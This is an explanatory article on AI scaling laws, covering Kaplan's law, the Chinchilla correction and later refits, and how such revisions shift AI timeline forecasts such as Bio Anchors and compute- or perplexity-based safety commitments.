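# How forecasts and safety plans should handle sudden revisions to AI scaling laws

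## What is a scaling law, and what does it mean to revise one?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts an AI model's performance, chiefly from the model's size, the amount of data and the amount of computation used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, measure each one and draw a curve through the results. If the curve keeps its shape, they can estimate roughly how well a much larger model will do before anyone pays to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and cites projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

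The glossary of the same review defines scaling laws as "systematic relationships observed between key factors in AI development" and the resulting performance. They are empirical regularities, more like Moore's law (the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years) than the law of gravitation. Isola, introducing the subject to students at MIT, warned that nobody yet knows whether the results will hold up over time. Forecasts of AI progress, legal rules that apply above a given amount of computation, and companies' own safety commitments still rely on these regularities, several of which have changed abruptly since 2022.

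### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. By convention, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

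Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. The usual estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that made the subject prominent. Running one token through a model with N parameters takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 2N operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, another 4N. The total is about 6N per token, so training on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, roughly 8,000 times as much.

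Pretraining loss is a model's average error on text that developers held back from training. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are the same quantity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal figures, therefore treats the terms as equivalent.

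Losses are comparable only when the test text is the same and is split into tokens the same way. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token without making them better at prediction.

### The general formula

Most recent work uses some version of this equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

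L is the loss. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by having a finite model, and B/D^b is the loss added by having finite data. Researchers estimate E, A, B and the exponents a and b from their training runs.

Because the penalties add, a surplus of one resource cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose the model penalty is 0.3, the data penalty is 0.1 and both exponents are 0.3. Doubling the parameters then lowers the loss by 0.056, while doubling the data lowers it by only 0.019. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, calls a model in this position capacity-limited and one in the opposite position data-limited. Under a fixed compute budget, the number of parameters N can grow only if the amount of data D shrinks, and the split that gives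 the lowest loss is the compute-optimal allocation. That split depends on the fitted exponents, which differ between Kaplan's law and its successor, Chinchilla.

The shape of the curve is a power law, and a power law becomes a straight line on a log-log plot, where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. Let X be whichever resource is varying, with the others plentiful. Then L − E = K/X^α, where K is a constant, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

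log(L − E) = log K − α log X

This is the equation of a line with slope −α. Every tenfold increase in the resource removes the same fraction of the excess loss, meaning the loss above the floor. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) states that halving the excess loss requires 2^(1/α) times as much of the resource. That is about ten times as much when α is 0.3 and about a thousand times as much when α is 0.1, so small differences in the fitted slope make very large differences in the resource needed.

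The line is straight only after the right floor is subtracted from the loss. Kaplan and his co-authors fitted a power law with no floor. They saw no bend in their data, though they noted that performance must flatten out before loss reaches zero. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) reports that later studies added a floor to get a better fit. The floor's value at the frontier is still uncertain. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list the unknown floor among the problems that Pachocki concedes in using loss as a safety measure.

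There are partial explanations of why loss should follow a power law. In one that Zhao and Ren work through, data contains features ranked from common to rare. The feature of rank r appears with probability proportional to 1/r^ζ, and not knowing it adds loss proportional to 1/r^β. If a model learns each feature the first time it appears, the loss due to features it has not yet met falls in proportion to 1/D^((β−1)/ζ). Real training violates these assumptions, because examples resemble one another and a model often needs to see a feature more than once. Still, the derivation shows how the exponent can depend on both the kind of data and the way the model learns, so a change in either can move it. Zhao and Ren therefore treat an exponent as a description of one family of models over the range where it was measured, with uncertainty that grows the further a forecast extends beyond that range.

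Scaling laws also depend on researchers' choices. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys the literature and describes how the equation, the training setup and the optimisation method can each affect the fitted law. Published studies disagree even on the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

### Four regularities that share the name

The formula above relates inputs to loss. People also use "scaling law" for three other relationships, or reason as if those had scaling laws too, and much confusion about revisions comes from failing to distinguish the four.

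One of these connects loss to capability. Buyers care about whether a model can write software or answer medical questions, not about its loss. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is a good research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at tasks. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Individual skills can also arrive suddenly while loss falls smoothly, and Bengio and his co-authors report that researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

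Another regularity relates capability to time rather than to inputs. The best-known example is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update in which it doubled about every three and a half months for models from 2024 onwards, or about tenfold growth a year compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

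The inputs are also growing: Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and training datasets about 2.5-fold. Fivefold annual growth compounds to 125-fold in three years and about 3,000-fold in five. Their review includes both of these totals as possible growth by 2030, and they differ by two years of compounding.

Better methods are also an input. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of the halving time, at eight, six and seven and a half months, which equate to roughly a three- to fourfold gain each year. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a wider range of two- to sixfold. According to a comparison on Willison's blog (2026), GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and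 a small open project can now beat its benchmark score for about $73. That 600-fold fall includes cheaper hardware, so it overstates the part due to algorithms.

Forecasters often combine growth in training compute and in algorithmic efficiency into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress since some reference date. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. With the two- to sixfold range for efficiency, effective compute grows between tenfold and thirtyfold a year, and after four years the high estimate is 81 times the low one. This measure assumes that an efficiency gain is the same at every scale, so that it shifts the line on a log-log plot to the left without changing its slope. If a new method helps large models more than small ones, the slope changes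 and no single multiplier describes the gain.

### How a plan runs through all four

Suppose a developer has promised to have a new monitoring method working before its models can complete 40-hour tasks half the time, and it needs to set a deadline. Its current model can complete five-hour tasks at that rate. (The numbers are invented, apart from the growth rates above.) The next model will be ready in twelve months and will use fifteen times the effective compute. Under a fitted scaling law with an exponent of 0.15, the extra compute removes a third of the excess loss. Among the company's earlier models, a reduction of that size accompanied a fourfold increase in time horizon, which suggests the next model will reach 20 hours. At one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would reach 40 hours seven months after that, so the deadline is nineteen months away.

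An error in any one link can change the deadline, even if the rest of the calculation is right. If algorithmic progress stalls, effective compute grows only fivefold, excess loss falls by about a fifth, and the developer has longer than it thought. A smaller exponent also gives it more time. If better reinforcement learning doubles the time horizon at any given loss, the next model reaches 40 hours on the day it is finished, and the monitoring method arrives seven months late. If doublings take three and a half months, the deadline comes earlier, at fifteen and a half months.

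Pachocki's own proposal has this structure. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim, he extrapolates from recent progress and expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He asks developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a concrete standard. A perplexity limit restrains capability only to the extent that a given perplexity keeps corresponding to the same capability. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using reasoning models whose parameters are public. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, still rose about half as fast as the frontier of such models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over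 to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a cap on perplexity could slow capability gains by about half at most.

The trend over calendar time combines the other three, since inputs grow over time, loss falls as inputs grow, and capability rises as loss falls. The trend can therefore stay straight while its causes change, as when gains from reinforcement learning replace gains from larger models. It is convenient for forecasting, but it reveals little about why a forecast failed.

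### Three kinds of revision

A *corrected fit* is a revision made because the old law was wrong about the quantities it described. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed with their Chinchilla model that following Kaplan's law put too much of a compute budget into parameters and too little into data. The underlying relationship had not changed, so more careful experiments could in principle have exposed the error earlier.

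When a *new input* becomes important, the old law may still be accurate but no longer cover what matters. This happened in 2024 with reasoning models, which generate long intermediate steps before they answer. They gave developers a second way to improve capability, by spending compute on reinforcement learning and at the time of use. Rerunning the old experiments would not have revealed this, because they did not include that compute as a variable.

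A *change of pace* means that the same quantity moves faster or slower than before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity on a fixed set of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This need not contradict any formula linking inputs to loss, because a company that adds effective compute more quickly moves down the same curve faster.

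A single event can belong to more than one kind. Reasoning models were a new input, and they also appeared as a change of pace on charts of capability over time. Statisticians call such a point a structural break, after which the relationship that generated the earlier data no longer has the same parameters. If capability followed the line y = p + qt before a break at time T, it follows y = p + qt + s + g(t − T) afterwards. The term s is a level shift, a one-off jump that leaves the pace unchanged. The term g is a slope change, a lasting difference in pace. Both can happen at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight candidate curves on four measures of capability. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a jump between them and a trend two to three times as fast for the reasoning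 models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The two terms have very different consequences for planners. Suppose an index rises ten points a year and two milestones are 30 and 60 points away, so they are due in three and six years. A jump of five points, with the pace unchanged, brings both forward by six months. Doubling the pace brings the nearer one forward by eighteen months and the further one by three years.

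## What changed when Chinchilla replaced Kaplan's law?

Chinchilla corrected an estimate of how best to divide a training budget between model size and data. From 2020 until early 2022, developers of the largest models mostly followed Kaplan's law and built models several times too large for the data they used.

### Two rules for dividing a budget

Kaplan and colleagues found that the compute-optimal number of parameters grows as C^0.73. Because C ≈ 6ND, the exponents for parameters and tokens must add up to one, so the optimal number of tokens grows as C^0.27. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) put both exponents at about 0.5.

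With 100 times as much compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 29 times as many parameters, trained on about 3.5 times as many tokens. Hoffmann's rule increases both tenfold. Each hundredfold increase in compute therefore reduces the ratio of tokens to parameters more than eightfold under Kaplan's rule but leaves it unchanged under Hoffmann's.

Kaplan's advice improved on earlier practice. Researchers had usually trained a model until its loss almost stopped falling. Kaplan and his co-authors calculated that a model 2.7 times larger, stopped while its loss was still about 10% above its eventual level, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. Hoffmann's team agreed that training of large models should stop early, but not nearly as early as Kaplan's rule implied.

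*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) concluded that "big models may be more important than big data," and developers acted on it. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Within two years, one of the largest models, Megatron-Turing NLG, had three times as many parameters but was trained on 270 billion tokens.

The 2020 paper itself contained a warning sign. If data grows with compute only as C^0.27, Kaplan's formula for data-limited models lets loss fall only as about C^-0.03, but his formula for compute has loss falling faster, as C^-0.05. The two formulas must eventually conflict, and the paper estimated that this would happen at about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Kaplan's team suggested that models might run out of information to extract from text around that point. With hindsight, the conflict seems better explained by the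 paper allocating too little data. DeepMind's Gopher, published in 2021, used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, two-thirds of the estimated amount.

### How Hoffmann's team measured the split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split by three methods.

In one method, the Chinchilla researchers fixed a range of model sizes and trained each for four different lengths of time. They then picked the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. The optimal model size grew with compute C as C^0.50.

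"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (the Chinchilla paper) also trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget, plotting loss against model size gives a valley, because the smallest models are too small and the largest have seen too little text. A parabola fitted to each valley locates the model size with the lowest loss. Across the budgets, this best size grew as compute to the power 0.49.

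"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", the Chinchilla paper, fitted L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b to the final losses of all its runs, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With this fit, the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.46.

The calculation behind the third estimate is short. Raising N by 1% and lowering D by 1% leaves compute unchanged, so at the best split this trade must neither raise nor lower the loss. That happens when

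aA/N^a = bB/D^b

Combining this with C = 6ND gives an optimal N proportional to C^(b/(a+b)) and an optimal D proportional to C^(a/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as compute grows. *Chinchilla*'s ratio of 20 tokens per parameter also depends on the constants A and B. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates that with both exponents near 0.35, B has to be about 2.85 times A to produce that ratio.

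### Gopher against Chinchilla

All three methods implied that the best size for Gopher's compute budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, far below its actual 280 billion. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens with about the same compute.

The table below puts both models into a later and better fit of the same formula, from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research organisation Epoch AI:

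L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The top row shows what Kaplan's rule, taken literally, would have recommended for Gopher's budget.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss from finite model | Loss from finite data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 800 billion | 120 billion | 0.15 | 0.035 | 0.185 | 2.04 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
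| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher's loss came mostly from a shortage of data, and Chinchilla's penalties are nearly equal. The top row probably makes Kaplan's rule look better than it is, because the formula fits badly below about 0.4 tokens per parameter. DeepMind had already chosen a much smaller model than the rule implied.

A difference of 0.026 in loss is 14% of Gopher's excess loss, which takes a lot of compute to reduce. By the same formula, a run that divided its compute well between model size and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

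The gains were easier to see on benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla's accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and it did better than Gopher in 51 subjects. Forecasters surveyed in 2021 had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of varied language problems, Chinchilla's average accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 54.4% for Gopher.

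The new split may not explain all of this. DeepMind also used a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), which its own tests showed to be better, and slightly changed the tokenizer and the mix of text. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann's team gave less weight to the language-modelling tests for that reason. The comparison also covered only two large runs, with nothing tested at intermediate scales. Still, the team made its prediction before training Chinchilla, and the results confirmed it, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data.

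### Why Kaplan's fit misled

Hoffmann's team attributed the difference from Kaplan's result to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, which improves the final loss. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model, so a loss measured partway through came from a model whose learning rate was still high. This made short training runs look worse than they were.

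The explanation was plausible, and it turned out to be mostly wrong. Two papers from 2024 tested it and found other causes.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, pointed to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers for the rest of the network to process, because the curves were cleaner without it. The omission hardly matters in a large model. By Pearce and Song's approximation, the embedding table adds less than 5% to a model with a billion other parameters, but it makes up half of the total when there are 10 million other parameters and more than 80% when there are one million. Kaplan's models ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, so leaving out the table distorted the sizes of the smallest models most, which tilted the whole fitted line.

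To check, Pearce and Song assumed Chinchilla's formula was correct, simulated training runs over Kaplan's range of sizes, and counted parameters as Kaplan had, without embeddings. The simulated data gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which constants they used, although the formula that generated it has an exponent near 0.5. They then trained five tiny models and, from the same runs, got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

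In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result with real training runs and then corrected one factor at a time. They used two datasets and over 900 runs.

| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
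| Warmup shortened | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The output layer converts the network's final numbers into a probability for every possible next token. Kaplan's team did not count this layer's compute, which understated the total compute per token by about 10% for the larger models in these experiments and about 90% for the smallest.

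Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was longer than a small model's entire ideal training run, so small models needed extra data just to complete warmup. This made data seem more useful at small scale than it was, and made its value seem to grow more slowly with compute than it did.

The last correction mainly concerned batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its weights. Kaplan's batches were so large that the best small models were updated only a few hundred times.

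Hoffmann attributed the difference between the two laws to matching the learning-rate decay to each run, but that change moved the exponent by only 0.03. The exponent in the final row reaches 0.5 without any decay.

The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's raw result was 0.88. His team noticed the batch-size problem and adjusted for it afterwards, which lowered the figure to 0.73. Porian and colleagues got almost the same number, 0.72, by tuning the optimiser and leaving the other two errors in place. So the papers differ somewhat on how much of the discrepancy comes from the parameter count. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap between 0.73 and 0.5 to it. In Porian and colleagues' step-by-step experiments, the counting error accounts for between two-fifths and half of a larger gap, and warmup accounts for a good part of the rest.

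They do agree that every one of these errors shrinks as models grow. Kaplan's team saw a very straight line over many orders of magnitude, but part of its slope came from small-model effects that would fade at the scales where developers meant to use it. They couldn't have detected this from how closely the line fit the data. They did caution that they might have failed to tune some setting that affects scaling, and that without a theory it was hard to say when to trust the results.

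### The replacement had errors too

Chinchilla's headline result has held up well, but its fitted formula has not. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 data points from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They set aside five outliers and refitted the formula, and their constants differed from the published ones by far more than chance would explain.

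One cause was rounding. The paper printed the data exponent as 0.28, but its source files had 0.2849. Because D is large, around 10^11, this small difference inflates the data penalty by about 13%.

The other cause was that Hoffmann's team averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it reached the best answer. The same mistake produced implausibly narrow error bars. The team reported an 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent, which would have required about 600,000 training runs, but they had fewer than 500. One of the paper's lead authors has confirmed the mistake.

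The faulty formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which conflicted with the model DeepMind built and with the paper's other two methods. The refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter and an exponent of 0.51, so all three methods now agree. It also reduces Chinchilla's predicted loss advantage over Gopher from 0.047 to 0.026.

By then, several studies had already relied on the incorrect constants. Besiroglu and colleagues list some of Epoch AI's own, including an estimate of the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers. Even with correct constants, the best model size remains uncertain. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, the refit is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10^26 FLOP, that means a model with between 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters.

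A more recent challenge concerns the shape of the formula. Because Chinchilla's penalties simply add, extra data is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a paper from Meta, tested this on two large grids of training runs and found that it is false: increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate gains would suggest. They propose

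L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

When k is 1, this is Chinchilla's formula. When k is below 1, data and parameters reinforce each other. For example, if k is 0.5 and the model term is 0.15, adding enough data to cut the data term from 0.10 to 0.01 lowers excess loss from 0.50 to 0.40. If a larger model has already brought the model term down to 0.06, the same extra data lowers excess loss from 0.40 to 0.26.

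On the two grids, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45, and the new form usually cut prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The improvement was greatest for lopsided runs, those with very little or very much data for the model's size. Raising the sum to a power does not move its lowest point, so the equation for the best split stays the same, but the fitted constants change, and so do the recommendations. When the two forms were fitted to Farseer, the one of these grids that came from another team, and extrapolated to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Chinchilla's gave a best ratio of about 380 tokens per parameter and the new one gave between 20 and 40.

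This disagreement is huge, but it does not yet amount to another revision on the scale of 2022. The best ratio rises with compute on Meta's own grid but falls on Farseer. On Chinchilla's original data, the fitted k is 0.77, and the new formula is about as accurate as the old one. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in how each team tuned its training runs may explain part of the variation. The estimated loss floor is also unstable. On Farseer it drops from 0.45 to 0.03 when k is free to vary, because none of the runs was large enough to show where loss levels off. For now, the safest conclusion is that 20 tokens per parameter was a good ratio for DeepMind's data and methods in 2022, and that the best ratio can differ for other data.

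### From parameters to data, and then to smaller models

The immediate effect of Chinchilla was to make text the scarce resource. By Hoffmann's estimates, a model the size of GPT-3 should have trained on at least 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times what it got. A trillion-parameter model would need about 21 trillion tokens and over 200 times Gopher's compute. Money and effort that might have gone into fitting ever larger models onto more chips had a better use in collecting and cleaning text. (The same finding moved forecasts of AI progress, in both directions.)

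The Chinese company DeepSeek found that, for the same compute, better text favours a larger model trained on fewer tokens, so improving the data can make up for part of a data shortage.

Developers then chose to train models on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 to 1. A compute-optimal split minimises only the cost of training, but a company also pays each time someone uses the model, and running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher and was four times cheaper to run. Kaplan's team had noted in 2020 that a model smaller than the optimum is useful once running costs count. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained above the 20-to-1 ratio as deliberately overtrained for this reason.

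By 2024, some open models were trained on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla recommended. In Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* data, the ratio is about 26 for Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, which is close to Chinchilla's, and 96 for Alibaba's Qwen2-72B. According to the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online table of open models, Microsoft trained the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 medium on 4.8 trillion tokens, which is over 340 per parameter. The ratio is harder to interpret for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Databricks' DBRX has 91 tokens per parameter if all 132 billion parameters count, and 333 if only the 36 billion active ones do.

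A company can justify the extra training compute if it will use the model heavily. By Epoch's refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters, half Chinchilla's size, reaches Chinchilla's loss with about 3.6 trillion tokens, which takes 30% more training compute. It then takes half as much compute to process each token, so the company saves compute overall once the model has processed about 2.5 trillion tokens, which a popular product can easily do.

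Shrinking the model much further eventually eliminates the saving. With 20 billion parameters, matching Chinchilla takes about 16 trillion tokens and more than three times the training compute, so the smaller model saves compute overall only after nearly 14 trillion tokens of use. Below about 11 billion parameters, the loss from the model's size alone exceeds Chinchilla's entire excess loss, so under this formula no amount of training text would let the model match Chinchilla.

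## Why did the same revision lengthen some timelines and shorten others?

After Chinchilla, developers could get a better model from the same compute. That should have brought forecasts of powerful AI forward, yet the date in the best-known forecast of the time moved back by several years. Forecasters got a later date if they held the size of the future model fixed and an earlier one if they held its performance fixed, and the arithmetic was sound either way.

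### How Bio Anchors works

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters call the method Bio Anchors because it uses the human brain as evidence of how much compute such a model needs. The estimate depends on how much compute training would take with 2020 methods and on how the amount a developer can afford grows over time.

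Most of the weight in the first half rests on one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the compute needed to run the model for one subjective second, the time it takes to process as much material as a person does in a second. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second and that the model would need ten times as many. P is the number of parameters. Based on the networks of 2020, she expected roughly 30 operations per parameter per second. Dividing F by this gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

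K·P^α is the number of training examples, and her working estimate was 1,700 × P^0.8. H, the effective horizon length, is how much subjective time must pass before anyone can tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word and could be months for learning a complex new skill.

Cotra applied the formula to a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), 10^11 operations per subjective second and about 3 billion parameters. Under these assumptions, training would take about 65 billion examples and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which she estimated would cost $200 million.

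She did not know the right horizon for a transformative model, so she used three ranges and added three anchors based on other reasoning. The weights below come from Epoch AI's summary of her work.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short | Horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
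| Neural network, medium | Horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long | Horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% covers the chance that every anchor is far too low.

For the second half, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The combined forecast had a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and gave about an 8% chance of a transformative model before 2030.

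### Fixed size or fixed loss

Chinchilla found that the best amount of training data grows in proportion to model size, which would make the exponent α 1 instead of 0.8. A model 100,000 times larger than today's would then need 100,000 times as many examples instead of 10,000 times as many, so training it would take ten times as much compute as Cotra's formula implied. In an online discussion in 2022, one forecaster drew this conclusion and estimated a delay of a few years for anyone who trusted the neural-network anchors.

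Another participant objected that the news should shorten timelines, since developers could now reach any given performance with less compute. According to a further reply, Chinchilla ought to bring the real date forward but pushes the Bio Anchors date back, because Cotra based P on the brain. If a model of a given size can benefit from more training than previously thought, her target requires more compute, but the formula doesn't account for the resulting model also being better. The forecaster who had started the discussion accepted this but thought the compute saved amounted to much less than several years of progress.

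The two readings give very different results for Gopher. A better split of compute between model size and data could have matched its loss with about half the compute, but by Hoffmann's estimates, training a model of Gopher's size on the right amount of data would take about 17 times the compute DeepMind used.

Holding performance fixed suits the forecast's purpose better, because a transformative model doesn't need a particular number of parameters. The forecast used parameters as a proxy for ability, and a model trained on more data per parameter can be smaller for the same ability. The sensible response to Chinchilla was therefore to raise α and lower P together, but nobody knew how far to lower P. The assumption has also spread beyond Cotra's forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Tom Davidson's later takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE model both took their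 compute requirement from the same method.

One forecaster had built a replica of the neural-network anchor and updated it with the new numbers. The exponent rose from 0.8 (standard deviation 0.2) to 1 (standard deviation 0.1). The data needed to train a trillion-parameter model rose from a median of about 160 billion examples to 21.2 trillion, Hoffmann's figure. The median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, the 5th percentile by 2 and the 95th by 3.5.

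The exponent explains little of that rise, even though the argument had been about it. On the central values, the new figure for a trillion parameters alone adds 2.1 orders of magnitude, and extending the steeper rule from there to 3 × 10^14 parameters adds only another 0.5. The replica also applies a rule measured on next-token prediction to tasks with horizons of hours or years, which Hoffmann's experiments did not cover. Cotra's distribution for α was broad, with substantial weight on 1 and above, so the revision should have moved her full forecast less than her central estimate.

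The saving at fixed loss was smaller. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that switching from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels, and by a factor of less than ten across much of the range of compute in use. Even this estimate assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, examined 45 language models from 2018 to 2022 and found that they fell between the two rules, so the real saving was probably lower.

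Nardo also considered a fixed supply of text. With an illustrative cap of 3.2 trillion tokens, developers would have run out in May 2025 on their earlier path, but in December 2023 if they followed Hoffmann's split. After that, extra compute could only go into parameters, so a shortage of text could cancel part of the saving.

### From orders of magnitude to years

If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, changing the compute requirement by n orders of magnitude moves the forecast date by n / log10(g) years. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, gives g as 3.6 in Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts and 10.7 in Epoch AI's later measurements.

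| Held fixed | Compute needed | Date at 3.6× a year | Date at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (new exponent only, model 100,000 times larger) | 10 times more | 1.8 years later | 1.0 year later |
| Size (all changes in the replica) | 316 times more | 4.5 years later | 2.4 years later |
| Loss (Gopher's) | 2 times less | 0.5 years earlier | 0.3 years earlier |
| Loss (Gundlach and colleagues' estimate) | 3.7 times less | 1.0 year earlier | 0.6 years earlier |

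The delays apply to the neural-network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, so the whole forecast moves less than those anchors do. But Cotra expected growth to slow after a rapid build-up to 2025. Her later trends compound to only about 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace 2.5 orders of magnitude take more than six years.

### A forecast built on the fitted curve

In 2023 Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a forecast that sets a fixed performance target and does not use the human brain as a reference point. The target is a model whose scientific writing a trained judge cannot distinguish from a human expert's over a long enough stretch of text.

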